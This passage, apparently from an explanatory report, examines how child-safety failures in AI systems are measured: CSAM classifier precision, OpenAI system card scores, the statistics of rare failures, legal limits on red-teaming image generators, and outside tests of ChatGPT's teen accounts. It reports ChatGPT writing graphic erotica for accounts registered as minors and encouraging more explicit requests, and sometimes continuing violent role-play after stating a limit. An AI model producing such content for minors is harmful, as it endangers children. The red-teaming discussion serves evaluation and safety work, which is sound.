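Hash matching makes abusive images even rarer among those the classifier checks. Suppose a service has 10 million images, 1,000 of them abusive, and its classifier has 85% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. By itself, the classifier would correctly flag 850 images and raise about 10,000 false alarms, for a precision of about 8%. If hash matching had already removed 800 of the abusive images, the classifier would flag 170 of the remaining 200 and raise about as many false alarms. Its precision would fall below 2%, although the two methods together would have caught 970 of the 1,000 abusive images. Low classifier precision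 can therefore be partly a result of effective hash matching.

Harmless images that resemble abuse also lower precision, as harmless messages that resemble prohibited ones do for text classifiers. A classifier could have a much higher false alarm rate on a family photo site, which has many pictures of children at the beach, than on a test set of miscellaneous pictures.

OpenAI therefore also compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about as many abusive ones. Newsroom America does not identify the existing tool. OpenAI was using Thorn's classifier on uploads in September 2025, but the comparison may have involved a different tool.

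The change in precision follows from those two results. If the old tool flagged *F* images and *T* of them were abusive, its precision was *T* / *F*. The new classifier finds the same *T* abusive images with only 0.52 × *F* flags, so its precision is *T* / (0.52 × *F*), which is higher by a factor of 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9. OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse is the same result, rounded.

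The ratio is not enough to calculate either tool's precision. Suppose the old tool made 1,000 flags, the new one made 520, and both found the same number of abusive images. If 100 of the old tool's flags were correct, precision would rise from 10% to 19%, and false alarms would fall from 900 to 420. If 400 were correct, precision would rise from 40% to 77%, and false alarms would fall from 600 to 120. If the two tools did find equal numbers of abusive images, at least 48% of the old tool's flags were wrong, because the new tool's precision would otherwise exceed 100%.

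This is a large improvement for reviewers, who would look at about half as many images to find the same amount of abuse. Recall does not improve, because finding the same number of abusive images as before means missing about the same number. The number missed is unknown because people do not review millions of unflagged uploads. The two tools may also have found different images. If each found 100 abusive images and 80 were the same, using both would find 120 but would also produce more false alarms.

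### What the early partners found

Three companies tested the classifier before its release: Fal, which hosts image and video generators for developers; invideo AI, which makes a video-generation tool; and SafetyKit, which sells moderation software. Each company measured something different, so their results are not on the same scale.

| Company | Result | What it measures | What it leaves open |
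|---|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | Precision at a high threshold | How much abuse scored lower |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often a flag ended in enforcement | How many other flags were correct |
| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases of drawings or animations that sexualise children | Recall for drawn material | How many lawful drawings it flagged |

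Fal's 72% is high for such a rare category, but it covers only the images the classifier was most confident about. Some of the remaining 28% could have been known CSAM, or images that broke fal's rules without meeting the definition of CSAM.

The "one in four" figure from invideo AI is the hardest to interpret, because a company might decline to ban someone if the flag was wrong, if the evidence was ambiguous, or if several flags belonged to one account. The figure therefore doesn't establish that the classifier had 25% precision or that it worked three times better at fal.

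SafetyKit's 90% recall is encouraging because drawings have no real person whose age a system could estimate, and a classifier trained on photographs might have done badly on them. But it is easy to raise recall by flagging more images overall. A service that allows adult cartoons would need to know how many of those the classifier flags before relying on it.

### Choosing a threshold

The card describes in detail how precision and recall trade off, so operators can choose a threshold for their own service. Wrongly flagging an image can start a criminal investigation, whereas wrongly flagging text often just denies a user one answer. In 2022, The New York Times reported that Google had closed a father's account over photographs of his toddler that he had taken for a doctor. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google did not restore the account.

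Services have good reason to use more than one threshold. A service might block an image automatically at a moderate score, since a wrong block does little harm, but report the user only after a trained person has reviewed the image. The threshold for review then depends on how many images staff can examine. If a team can examine 500 images a day, a threshold that flags 5,000 will create a backlog in which urgent cases wait behind false alarms.

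Small companies may lack the means to review and report what the classifier finds. ROOST's free software, Coop, provides review queues, an appeals process and a connection to NCMEC. ROOST expects that wider access to such tools may increase reports even if abuse stays the same, because hotlines count what companies detect and report. A rise in reports after November 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that abuse had increased.

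### Calls for a shared test

Rodriguez and colleagues praised the card as an advance for child safety. They said OpenAI deserved credit for disclosing the racial gap and should now investigate its causes and show improvement. They want every other provider to look for similar gaps. Camille François, one of the five authors, is the founding president of ROOST, OpenAI's partner for the launch. Their argument for disclosure does not depend on that connection, and their article prominently reported the card's most embarrassing number.

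Companies have had reasons not to publish their classifiers' error rates. The first to do so invites criticism and perhaps lawsuits, while competitors with worse products disclose nothing. Some people also worry that offenders could learn from published weaknesses. According to the April article in Tech Policy Press, offenders find weaknesses anyway, and services should have several layers of protection so that they don't depend on any one. This is a good argument for publishing summary figures such as recall by age group, but it is less convincing for detailed lists of what a classifier misses, which a developer can use without publishing.

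Even if every company published a card, the results would not be comparable, because each company would have used its own images and definitions. The April article therefore proposed closed evaluation servers. A trusted body such as NCMEC or the IWF would keep a set of verified images and run the classifiers that developers submit on it. Developers would get results broken down by type of content, demographic group and origin, without having access to the images.

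A closed server would allow a fair comparison of recall and could show whether the gap for Black children is specific to OpenAI. It would be less useful for predicting precision, which depends on each service's traffic. The organisers would also have to keep adding new material, because old cases would gradually stop resembling what people upload, and developers could tune their classifiers to the test over repeated submissions.

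In its card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks and acknowledges that no single company can create them. ROOST has begun a study of how accurate CSAM detection tools are. Rebecca Portnoff, who also worked on the experiments with blonde people and glasses, is leading the study.

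## How developers test for failures before release

A shared test of that kind would measure a single classifier. Before releasing a chatbot, a developer also needs to know how often the model itself produces forbidden content, and whether it does so more often than the model it will replace. Developers publish some of these results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's cards give separate scores for sexual content and for sexual content involving minors.

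### How a content evaluation works

The evaluator first collects prompts written by people, generated by a model, or taken from real conversations. Invented prompts tend to be tidier than what users type, while real ones cover only what users have already tried. A prompt is often a whole conversation ending with a user's message, since the earlier messages may contain the fact that makes a request forbidden. The collection should also include permitted requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

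The evaluator also has to decide which version of the system will answer the prompts. OpenAI runs its main content tests without the surrounding classifiers, to see how the model behaves on its own. For the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6, it used the lowest reasoning settings because most users get those. It let its GPT-Live-1 voice models pass harder work to other models during testing, as they would in the product.

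Next, a grader, usually another language model, scores each answer against the policy. OpenAI's two main measures, which it also used to test the GPT-4o image generator, are not_unsafe, the share of answers that stay within its policy, and not_overrefuse, the share of harmless requests that the model complies with. A not_unsafe score of 0.95 means that 50 answers in 1,000 broke the policy.

The not_unsafe measure does not measure helpfulness. A refusal, a careful partial answer and an off-topic paragraph all count as not unsafe. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) and the GPT-5.6 cards use not_unsafe as their primary measure, so a reader who sees only the headline table cannot tell whether a model improved by judging requests better or by refusing more. In the GPT-4o tests, not_overrefuse fell as not_unsafe rose.

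The grader makes mistakes, so people need to label a sample of the answers without seeing the grader's labels. The sample has to include answers that the grader passed, or nobody will find the violations it missed. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are unsafe, and the grader catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. In 10,000 answers, it flags 90 unsafe ones and 99 safe ones. The model scores 0.981 when the correct score is 0.990, and more than half of the flagged answers are safe.

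If the evaluator knows the grader's error rates, it can correct for them:

true unsafe rate = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Here *q* is the share of answers that the grader flagged, *r* is the grader's recall and *f* is its false positive rate. In the example, the formula gives (0.0189 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), or 1%. OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.6 give no grader error rates alongside their content scores, so readers cannot make this correction.

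Finally, the developer compares the new model with the old one on the same prompts. A constant error in the grader matters less here because it affects both models. However, the grader may misjudge a new model that writes in an unfamiliar style. OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different system cards because its policies, graders and prompts change over time, so each card lists several older models beside the new ones.

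### Why OpenAI switched to harder prompts

On OpenAI's older standard set of prompts, GPT-5 scored close to the maximum of 1 in the category of sexual content involving minors. A test can't show which model is better when every model scores near the maximum. OpenAI calls this saturation, and eWeek quoted the company's explanation that older methods become "ineffective at showing meaningful differences".

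If one model is twice as likely as another to give an unsafe answer, the difference is easier to detect on hard prompts. With failure rates of 1% and 0.5% on 400 easy prompts, a developer would expect four failures and two, a difference that chance could easily produce or erase. With rates of 10% and 5% on 400 hard prompts, the developer would expect 40 and 20, a difference that chance would be much less likely to produce.

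OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks from difficult conversations that real users had with its models, choosing cases in which existing models did not yet give ideal answers.

Because of how OpenAI chose the prompts, scores on the hard set don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. If a developer retested a model on 100 conversations in which it had failed, the model might fail most of them again, even if it failed in only one of every 100,000 ordinary conversations. A score of 0.95 therefore doesn't mean that one in 20 answers to ordinary users is unsafe.

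### The scores for GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 as three models. Sol is the most capable, Terra is cheaper, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares them with four earlier "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. All scores are not_unsafe scores on the hard prompts, measured without outside safeguards.

| Model (July card) | Sexual | Sexual/minors |
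|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.933 | 0.916 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.940 | 0.948 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.933 | 0.966 |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 0.944 | 0.938 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.948 | 0.973 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.966 | 0.974 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.944 | 0.974 |

In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, a model that answers quickly, with new versions of Sol and Luna in ChatGPT. The card for that update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), compares the new versions with earlier Instant models.

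| Model (August card) | Sexual | Sexual/minors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.888 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.836 | 0.829 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | 0.970 | 0.939 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 0.914 | 0.922 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | 0.974 | 0.966 |

The "sexual" column measures how well the models follow OpenAI's own rule, which prohibits graphic erotica for adults. For a company that allows erotica, the relevant column is "sexual/minors". Neither table shows how often the models refused requests that the policy allows.

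The cards do not list the number of prompts in each category, but the scores suggest that "sexual" has 268. That is the smallest number of prompts that could produce all thirteen scores in the category, which are rounded to three decimal places. If the set has 268 prompts, the margin of error on Sol's July score is about ±2.7 percentage points. The differences between the seven models' "sexual" scores in July are therefore too small to rank them.

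The drop in August was larger. Sol's score of 0.914 corresponds to 23 unsafe answers, compared with 8 for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. A gap that wide would occur by chance in only about one in a hundred comparisons. OpenAI acknowledges that Sol differed significantly from its predecessor in two categories, sexual content and gore. The company applies an additional safeguard in ChatGPT to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users.

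On sexual content involving minors, OpenAI found no significant difference between the August version of Sol and the June model. The June model was a fair baseline because users had it at the time, but it had scored lower than the May model. About 9 answers in 1,000 were unsafe in May, 61 in June and 78 for Sol in August. The May score of 0.991 requires at least 106 prompts. Even with that few, the decline from May to August would mean about eight unsafe answers instead of one, a difference that chance would produce roughly 4% of the time. Choosing the best earlier version as the baseline exaggerates the decline somewhat, but a developer that compares each model only with the one before it can miss a decline spread over several releases.

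### Estimating failures in ordinary use

OpenAI now also tests models on a roughly representative sample of past conversations to predict what happens in everyday use, a method it calls deployment simulation. For the July card, it sampled ChatGPT conversations that users had held with GPT-5.5, removed the final answer from each and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one. An automatic grader then labelled the new answers. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5, so that any distortion in the procedure would affect both models.

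The simulation predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers. OpenAI considered the rate low enough for release. These figures are for the model alone, before any classifier blocks an answer.

On the hard prompts, 5.2% of Sol's answers in the "sexual" category were unsafe, about 74 times the rate predicted for ordinary traffic. Sol scored slightly better than GPT-5.5 on these prompts (0.948 compared with 0.944) but worse in the simulation. This mismatch may mean little, because the difference on the hard prompts is within the margin of error. It could also be because the hard prompts cover known weaknesses of earlier models, and a new model can improve on those while developing others.

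The increase in the simulation is uncertain. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and it did not adjust for testing many categories at once. By this standard, testing ten categories in which nothing had changed would produce one false alarm on average. OpenAI's simulated rates for GPT-5.5 typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2, and by more in rarer categories. OpenAI also cautions that the grader's labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.02% of safe answers, those errors would account for more than a quarter of the 0.07%.

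The simulation could miss some failures. It uses only conversations from people who let OpenAI train on their data, and someone seeking forbidden material may well have opted out. It leaves out conversations with images. It also replaces only the last answer, so it cannot show how a story would have developed if the new model had written all of it.

The rarer a violation is, the more answers a developer must sample to detect a change in its rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 70 violations per 100,000 answers at OpenAI's 10% standard, a developer needs about 190,000 answers from each model. If violations were a hundred times rarer, detecting the same proportional rise would take about 19 million answers from each. Developers therefore need hard prompts to learn much about very rare categories such as sexual content involving minors, even though results on those prompts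 don't measure the rate in ordinary use.

### GPT-6 and the test for teenagers

The August card was the first to include separate tests for users under 18, whom OpenAI's policies protect more strictly. The tests cover six subjects, including sexual content, eating disorders and emotional reliance on the chatbot. On sexual content, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.984 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.971, compared with 0.962 for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. The prompts in these tests also come from difficult real conversations, and some are adversarial.

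OpenAI changed its reporting again in September. The main measure in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the "safe completion rate", which covers a model's actions as well as its writing. The card also plots safety on harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. Astra, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, did better than the GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 models on both, so it probably didn't become safer just by refusing more. It also scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six tests of safety for teenagers.

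The cheaper models did not all improve. OpenAI's system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, covers new versions of both models. According to news coverage of the card, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.904 on the under-18 test of sexual content, compared with 0.984 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Unsafe answers therefore rose from 16 to 96 in every 1,000.

The increase is unlikely to be due to chance unless the test was very small. With 300 prompts, the number of unsafe answers would have risen from about 5 to about 29. With 100, it would have risen from about 2 to 10, an increase that would happen by chance less than 5% of the time. A change in the prompts or the grader could explain part of a difference between results in separate cards, but not a difference between two models tested together.

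According to the same coverage, OpenAI replied that an extra classifier blocks such answers for teenagers, and that the score does not include its effect. This is a reasonable point about the product, since teenagers are affected only by the answers they see. The classifier would need to catch about 83% of the unsafe answers to bring GPT-6 Luna's failure rate on these prompts down to what GPT-5.6 Luna achieved without a classifier. That is plausible for sexual content, which classifiers recognise fairly well.

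But the older model had safeguards around it too. If the same classifier caught 90% of the unsafe answers from either model, 1.6 in 1,000 would have reached teenagers before and 9.6 would now, still six times as many. OpenAI would have to publish a score for the complete system to show that the classifier makes up for the difference. The classifier also protects only the teenagers OpenAI has identified as such.

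One outside test of the complete product gives some support to OpenAI's position. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that ChatGPT's refusal of explicit sexual role-play held up, but other protections for teenagers failed. GPT-6 Luna may also have changed since, as OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists another update to it on 29 October.

### How an average can hide a decline

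Someone looking only at the average of the six under-18 tests could have missed Luna's drop. A 0.08 drop in one of six equally weighted scores lowers the average by only 0.013, and modest gains in the other five would offset that.

An average score can hide a decline in one category, as it did in the July results for GPT-5.6. Averaged over all eight categories in the card, GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 0.931 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.930. The score for gore fell from 0.800 to 0.708, but higher scores in other categories, including sexual content involving minors, made up for nearly all of the drop.

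The problem is worse when the average counts every prompt equally and few prompts belong to the narrow category. If 1% of the prompts involve minors and the failure rate on those rises from 1% to 10%, the overall failure rate rises by only 0.09 percentage points. The "sexual/minors" score is also an average, so it could stay the same while a model gets better at refusing direct requests and worse at noticing a character's age in a long story.

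Other developers have published less detail by category. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, reported changes from the previous model on broad measures such as text safety. Google said the model had met its launch thresholds for child safety but did not state them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, gave overall rates of harmless answers and needless refusals, but described its child-safety tests without figures. Those tests covered single requests and longer conversations about subjects such as grooming and the sexualisation of minors. Early versions had sometimes answered ambiguous requests about children in too much detail before establishing what the user wanted, and Anthropic reported that the final versions did better.

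Both cards are older than GPT-5.6 and describe models since replaced, so they are only a rough guide to current practice. They do show a difference in approach. A launch threshold shows the public that a developer set a minimum standard, and Anthropic's account describes the kind of mistake its testers found. Outsiders can use OpenAI's numbers to spot a decline such as Luna's, but can learn little from them about what went wrong. Readers can't use any of these scores to rank the three companies, because each tests its own policy with its own prompts and grader.

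### What a test with no failures proves

A model that gives no unsafe answers in a test could still have a failure rate above zero, because a rare failure may not have come up. If each answer has a probability *p* of being unsafe, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To find a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, the evaluator looks for the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

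(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For large *n*, the solution is very close to 3 / *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no failures in 3,000 trials, the upper bound is about 0.1%, or 1,000 failures per million requests of the kind tested. The real number may be much lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show that.

Tightening the bound takes proportionally more trials. A developer would need 3 million trials without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that fewer than one such request in a million fails. A perfect score on 268 prompts, the likely size of OpenAI's "sexual" test, would leave an upper bound of about 1.1%. One failure in 3,000 trials would raise the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

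The trials also have to be independent. If an evaluator makes 3,000 prompts by rewording 300 requests in ten ways each, a model that handles one version of a request safely will probably handle the other nine safely. In the worst case, the test counts as only 300 trials, and the upper bound is 1%. Grader mistakes also raise the bound. If the grader catches only 90% of unsafe answers and finds none in 3,000 independent trials, the upper bound is about 0.11%.

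The bound applies only to requests like those in the test, and the consequences depend on how many of them a service receives. If a service handles a billion messages a day and 1 in 10,000 asks for content in the narrow category, it receives 100,000 such requests a day. A model that passed 3,000 tests without an error could still have a failure rate of 0.1%, which would mean 100 forbidden answers a day before any other safeguard acted.

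People trying to defeat a safeguard look for requests that work and can keep trying, so even a 0.1% chance of success per attempt grows to 63% over 1,000 independent attempts. OpenAI therefore reports results by number of attempts in its tests with adaptive attackers, which change their approach in response to the model's answers. The model passes at a given number of attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

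## Testing for material that is illegal to make, and tests by outsiders

A developer can estimate how often a model writes forbidden text by collecting and grading its answers. It cannot do the same for images of child sexual abuse, because every failure would be an illegal image. The tester may commit one crime by making the image and another by keeping it as evidence.

Kale and colleagues, in a research agenda of 15 open problems in AI and child safety, say this is one of four things that set the subject apart from other work on harmful content. The others are restricted access to data, offenders who work around safeguards, and the trauma that viewing the material can cause.

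### The legal position in the United States

Section 1466A of the US criminal code bans obscene images of minors engaged in sexually explicit conduct, including computer-generated ones. The law firm Traverse Legal explains in *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* that Congress added the obscenity requirement because the Supreme Court had struck down a broader ban on virtual images in 2002. The requirement gives testers little protection, because they cannot know in advance what a model will generate or whether a court would find it obscene. Other federal provisions cover images of identifiable real children.

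Federal law gives a defence to someone who possesses fewer than three such images and promptly destroys or reports them. This could help a person who came across one by accident, but not a team that set out to produce hundreds.

Riana Pfefferkorn has therefore proposed a safe harbor for red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail). According to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, the proposal would let companies test their models rigorously without fear of prosecution. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks US states for a similar "good-faith CSAM prevention safe harbor". But a state law could not protect a company from federal charges.

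Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees with Pfefferkorn about the law but doubts that xAI is much interested in making its model safer. A safe harbor would remove one reason not to test, but it would not make a reluctant company test. It would also need a way to distinguish testers from offenders who claim to be testing.

Releasing a model without testing it has legal risks too. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Wölfel, Valerius and Herbold, 2026) argues that developers, researchers and company representatives can be criminally liable for providing a model that others misuse, and that they can take steps to reduce the risk.

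### What Britain's new law allows

Britain had the same problem. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson (2025) wrote that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested whether an AI could produce CSAM, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images. The government's Crime and Policing Bill already included a power to authorise tests for CSAM. In November 2025, ministers proposed a broader power that also covered the other two categories and text such as advice on grooming.

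The bill became law as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April 2026, and its two sections on testing came into force on 29 June. Section 111 lets the Secretary of State, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. Until ministers have made those regulations and authorised a developer to test, a developer that generates an illegal image as a test has no more protection than before.

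The Act does not say which organisations may test. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* says ministers would be able to choose AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) adds that they could authorise people within government departments. Testers could examine tools that may have been built to make prohibited material, as well as ordinary products that users might misuse.

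The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation, allow ministers to suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees to cover the government's costs. They may also make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. Parliament will not vote on individual authorisations. The memorandum argues that the conditions will probably be technical and that ministers may need to change them quickly. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that a group of experts will work on protecting sensitive data, preventing leaks of illegal material and supporting the researchers, who may find the testing distressing.

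The defence can apply only to offences listed in the Act. These include those involving indecent images of children, intimate images of adults and extreme pornography, a category that covers some images of bestiality and sexual violence. The list does not include the Act's new offence on pornography showing sex between relatives. Once that offence is in force, a developer testing whether a model can produce realistic incest images could face a legal risk that the defence does not remove, unless ministers add the offence to the list.

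Testing under the Act is also voluntary. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to do more.

### Testing without making the material

Developers without legal protection have to rely on tests that stop before producing an illegal image. The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* advises companies to imitate how offenders misuse systems while staying within the law, but these two aims conflict for image generators.

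A tester can check the component concepts separately by asking an image model for ordinary pictures of children and for adult nudity. The model passes if it cannot produce at least one of the two. A model that never produces recognisable nudity in thousands of varied attempts is unlikely to produce sexual images of children. But the result applies only to the model as tested, and Kale and colleagues note that offenders train open models further on abuse material, using software with a simple graphical interface.

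If the model can produce both components, the tester has to assume that it can combine them, as the experiments with blonde people and glasses suggest. A company that wants its generator to draw both adult nudity and family scenes will therefore always fail this test. The company can use harmless pairs of concepts to test a method for keeping two concepts apart, but success with one pair does not prove that the method would work for children and sexual content.

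Chatbots are easier to test because the tester can use text alone. The tester disconnects any image generator and checks the replies to see whether the model recognises a forbidden request, perhaps after a long conversation that mentioned a character's age only once. This carries less legal risk in the United States, where the laws on abuse imagery cover pictures, although obscenity law can also apply to writing. A pass shows that the model handled those conversations safely in text, but not what an image generator would draw, because an image can contain things that the request never mentioned. Kale and colleagues describe fundamental gaps in safety assessments for anything other than text, and say that assessing video generators is largely unexplored.

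The developer of an image service can switch off the generator, send forbidden prompts to the refusal system and the input classifier, and count how many get through. If these safeguards block 9,900 of 10,000 prompts, anywhere from none to all of the remaining 100 might have produced an illegal image with the generator on. The developer therefore knows only that between 0% and 1% of the prompts would have produced an illegal image before any output check.

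The test also leaves out the output classifier, which has no images to examine. OpenAI could measure the combined recall of its prompt and image checks for other forbidden content, but a developer cannot lawfully collect the images needed to do this for CSAM. Kale and colleagues also warn that test prompts written by red teams may not reflect what offenders do. They add that no public benchmark exists for comparing these safeguards.

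Testers can inspect the training data without running the model. A clean result means that hash matching and classifiers found no abuse images, but uncatalogued ones may remain, and the model may still be able to produce such images by combining harmless concepts. Outsiders can rarely make this check, because most developers do not publish their training data. Some techniques can recover training images from a finished model, but Kale and colleagues point out that using them to look for CSAM relies on prompts that break US law.

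Kale and colleagues call for "image-free auditing" to get around this. One possibility is mechanistic interpretability, which studies the calculations inside a model, but they say nobody has explored it as a way to check for this ability. If researchers found a promising internal signal, someone would still have to confirm that it predicts what the model produces, which an authorised British tester might be able to do.

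Authorised testers would still have good reason to look at as few images as possible. Software can help by writing prompts and blurring the results. However, Kale and colleagues say that image generators are particularly vulnerable to prompts unlike those they were trained on, so human testers are still needed. They list the work's effect on those testers as another open problem.

### TechCrunch's test of teenagers' accounts

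Outsiders can more easily test whether a chatbot gives sexual text to teenagers, because an adult can open an account with a teenager's birth date. In April 2025, reporters at the technology news site TechCrunch registered ChatGPT accounts with ages from 13 to 17 and asked for sexual conversation. ChatGPT refused only once, according to Preston and Lawler (2025).

TechCrunch's *OpenAI is fixing a ‘bug’ that allowed minors to generate erotic conversations* (2025) reported that the chatbot wrote graphic erotica for some of these accounts and sometimes encouraged users to ask for more explicit material. OpenAI confirmed the problem, blamed a bug and said it was deploying a fix. It said its policies did not allow such replies to users under 18.

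The test was too small to estimate how often real teenagers received erotica, and the reporters deliberately asked for it. But OpenAI's rule was that these accounts should never receive such replies, so even a few showed that the safeguard was not working. OpenAI called the cause a bug, which suggests that it had written the right rule and the product had failed to apply it, but it did not say in its explanation which part failed.

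In June 2026, an outside security firm reported that ChatGPT had produced sexualised and violent images in tests, and OpenAI added safeguards.

### Common Sense Media's assessment of ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and features for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had just finished testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts, so it repeated the same prompts after the launch. The institute's report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on 7 October, covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them from before the launch. The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it.

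ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play, both before and after the launch. By the rule of three, if there were 50 such requests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. ChatGPT also turned down direct romantic advances, but it sometimes answered as the testers' partner when they asked questions that assumed a relationship. In violent role-play, it sometimes stated a limit and then continued the scene.

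The unfavourable rating came mainly from other tests, especially those on mental health. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a professional. ChatGPT provided a crisis resource for 77% of those prompts before the launch and 74% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, which is less likely to be due to chance, while the share that encouraged the user to speak to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%.

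Testers also created more than a dozen new accounts, linked them to parents' accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that most of this testing may have happened before the parental controls were fully active. OpenAI told the institute that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and later added this to its help pages. The institute checked its records and found that some accounts had been linked for longer and others for less. The delay may therefore not fully explain the missing alerts, but the institute did not say how many accounts were in each group.

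In another test, adults registered as 19-year-olds spent seven days posing as younger teenagers, and ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version, even when they said they were 13. OpenAI told Fried (2026, *Not safe for kids*) that its age estimate uses several signals and can take up to two weeks, and that some weaker protections apply in the meantime. The test was therefore too short to show whether the system would eventually have moved these accounts, but a child could spend those two weeks without the full protections.

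OpenAI also disputed the findings on crisis referrals, saying its larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the period. Both results could be correct, because the institute repeated a fixed set of prompts, while OpenAI's data reflected whatever teenagers were discussing at the time.

The institute acknowledges that, in a before-and-after design, a change in the underlying model could look like an effect of the new teen settings. OpenAI did replace the models behind ChatGPT in August, so some of the changes may have nothing to do with ChatGPT for Teens. The institute also did not measure how often its graders agreed with one another, and it did not test image generation, voice conversations or group chats. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies whose products it assesses, though the harsh rating gives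 little sign that the funding softened its judgement.

### What developers and outsiders tend to miss

Developers can easily miss failures in how the parts of a product work together. A model may respond safely in tests where it is told that the user is 14, but in actual use a fault in the product may keep the user's age from reaching it. Tests of the model alone would miss this fault, but a reporter with a few accounts could find it. Kale and colleagues say that most safety assessments focus on individual models, and that few cover how people use the whole system or how offenders move between platforms.

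A developer also usually grades answers against its own policy, so it will not notice when the policy is the problem. Outsiders can apply a different standard, though they may count behavior the developer intended as a failure. ChatGPT for Teens lets parents set study hours during which the chatbot starts in a tutoring mode, but teenagers can leave that mode. The institute considered this a flaw, while OpenAI told Fried that it was deliberate.

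Rare failures are hard for outsiders to find. The institute sent ChatGPT about 2,000 prompts after the launch. At the rate of disallowed sexual content that OpenAI predicted for GPT-5.6 Sol, that many ordinary answers would include only one or two violations, even before any classifier blocked them. Difficult prompts would reveal more failures, but, like OpenAI's hard set, they would not show the rate in everyday use.

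Outsiders also see only the final answer. When ChatGPT refused sexual role-play, the institute could not tell whether the model had declined or a classifier had blocked it. A developer can test each safeguard separately and find out whether the product depends on just one of them.

Outside test results can also go out of date quickly. The institute finished testing on 28 September, and OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Luna on 7 October. The institute's good result on sexual role-play therefore probably applies to earlier models, and it is weak evidence that OpenAI's extra classifier makes up for GPT-6 Luna's lower score with teenagers.

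The Youth AI Safety Institute has asked OpenAI to give independent researchers access to products before and after release, and to share the results of its own safety assessments. Outsiders could then look for problems before teenagers encounter them, and concentrate on the categories where OpenAI's results are weakest. Kale and colleagues caution that companies may have little incentive to provide such access. Even with access, outside testers would need legal protection to check whether an image generator produces CSAM.

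## Age checks and OpenAI's shelved adult mode

People who test a chatbot's answers assume that the service can tell whether the user is an adult. For most of its history, ChatGPT relied mainly on the age people gave when they signed up. OpenAI's plan to offer erotica to adults required stronger age checks, and the weakness of its checks became one of the reported arguments against the plan.

### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

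OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on 20 January 2026. According to its article *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model combines the user's stated age with signals such as how long the account has existed, when the user is usually active and how they use ChatGPT over time. The current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a user talks about. None of these signals is enough by itself to establish age. Someone who asks about algebra homework at four in the afternoon may be a pupil, a parent or a teacher, and the model can only learn which combinations of signals are more common among teenagers.

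The age prediction can override the birth date a user gave. A new estimate may also move an account that has had adult settings for months into the teen version. The owner then gets an email and a prompt to verify their age.

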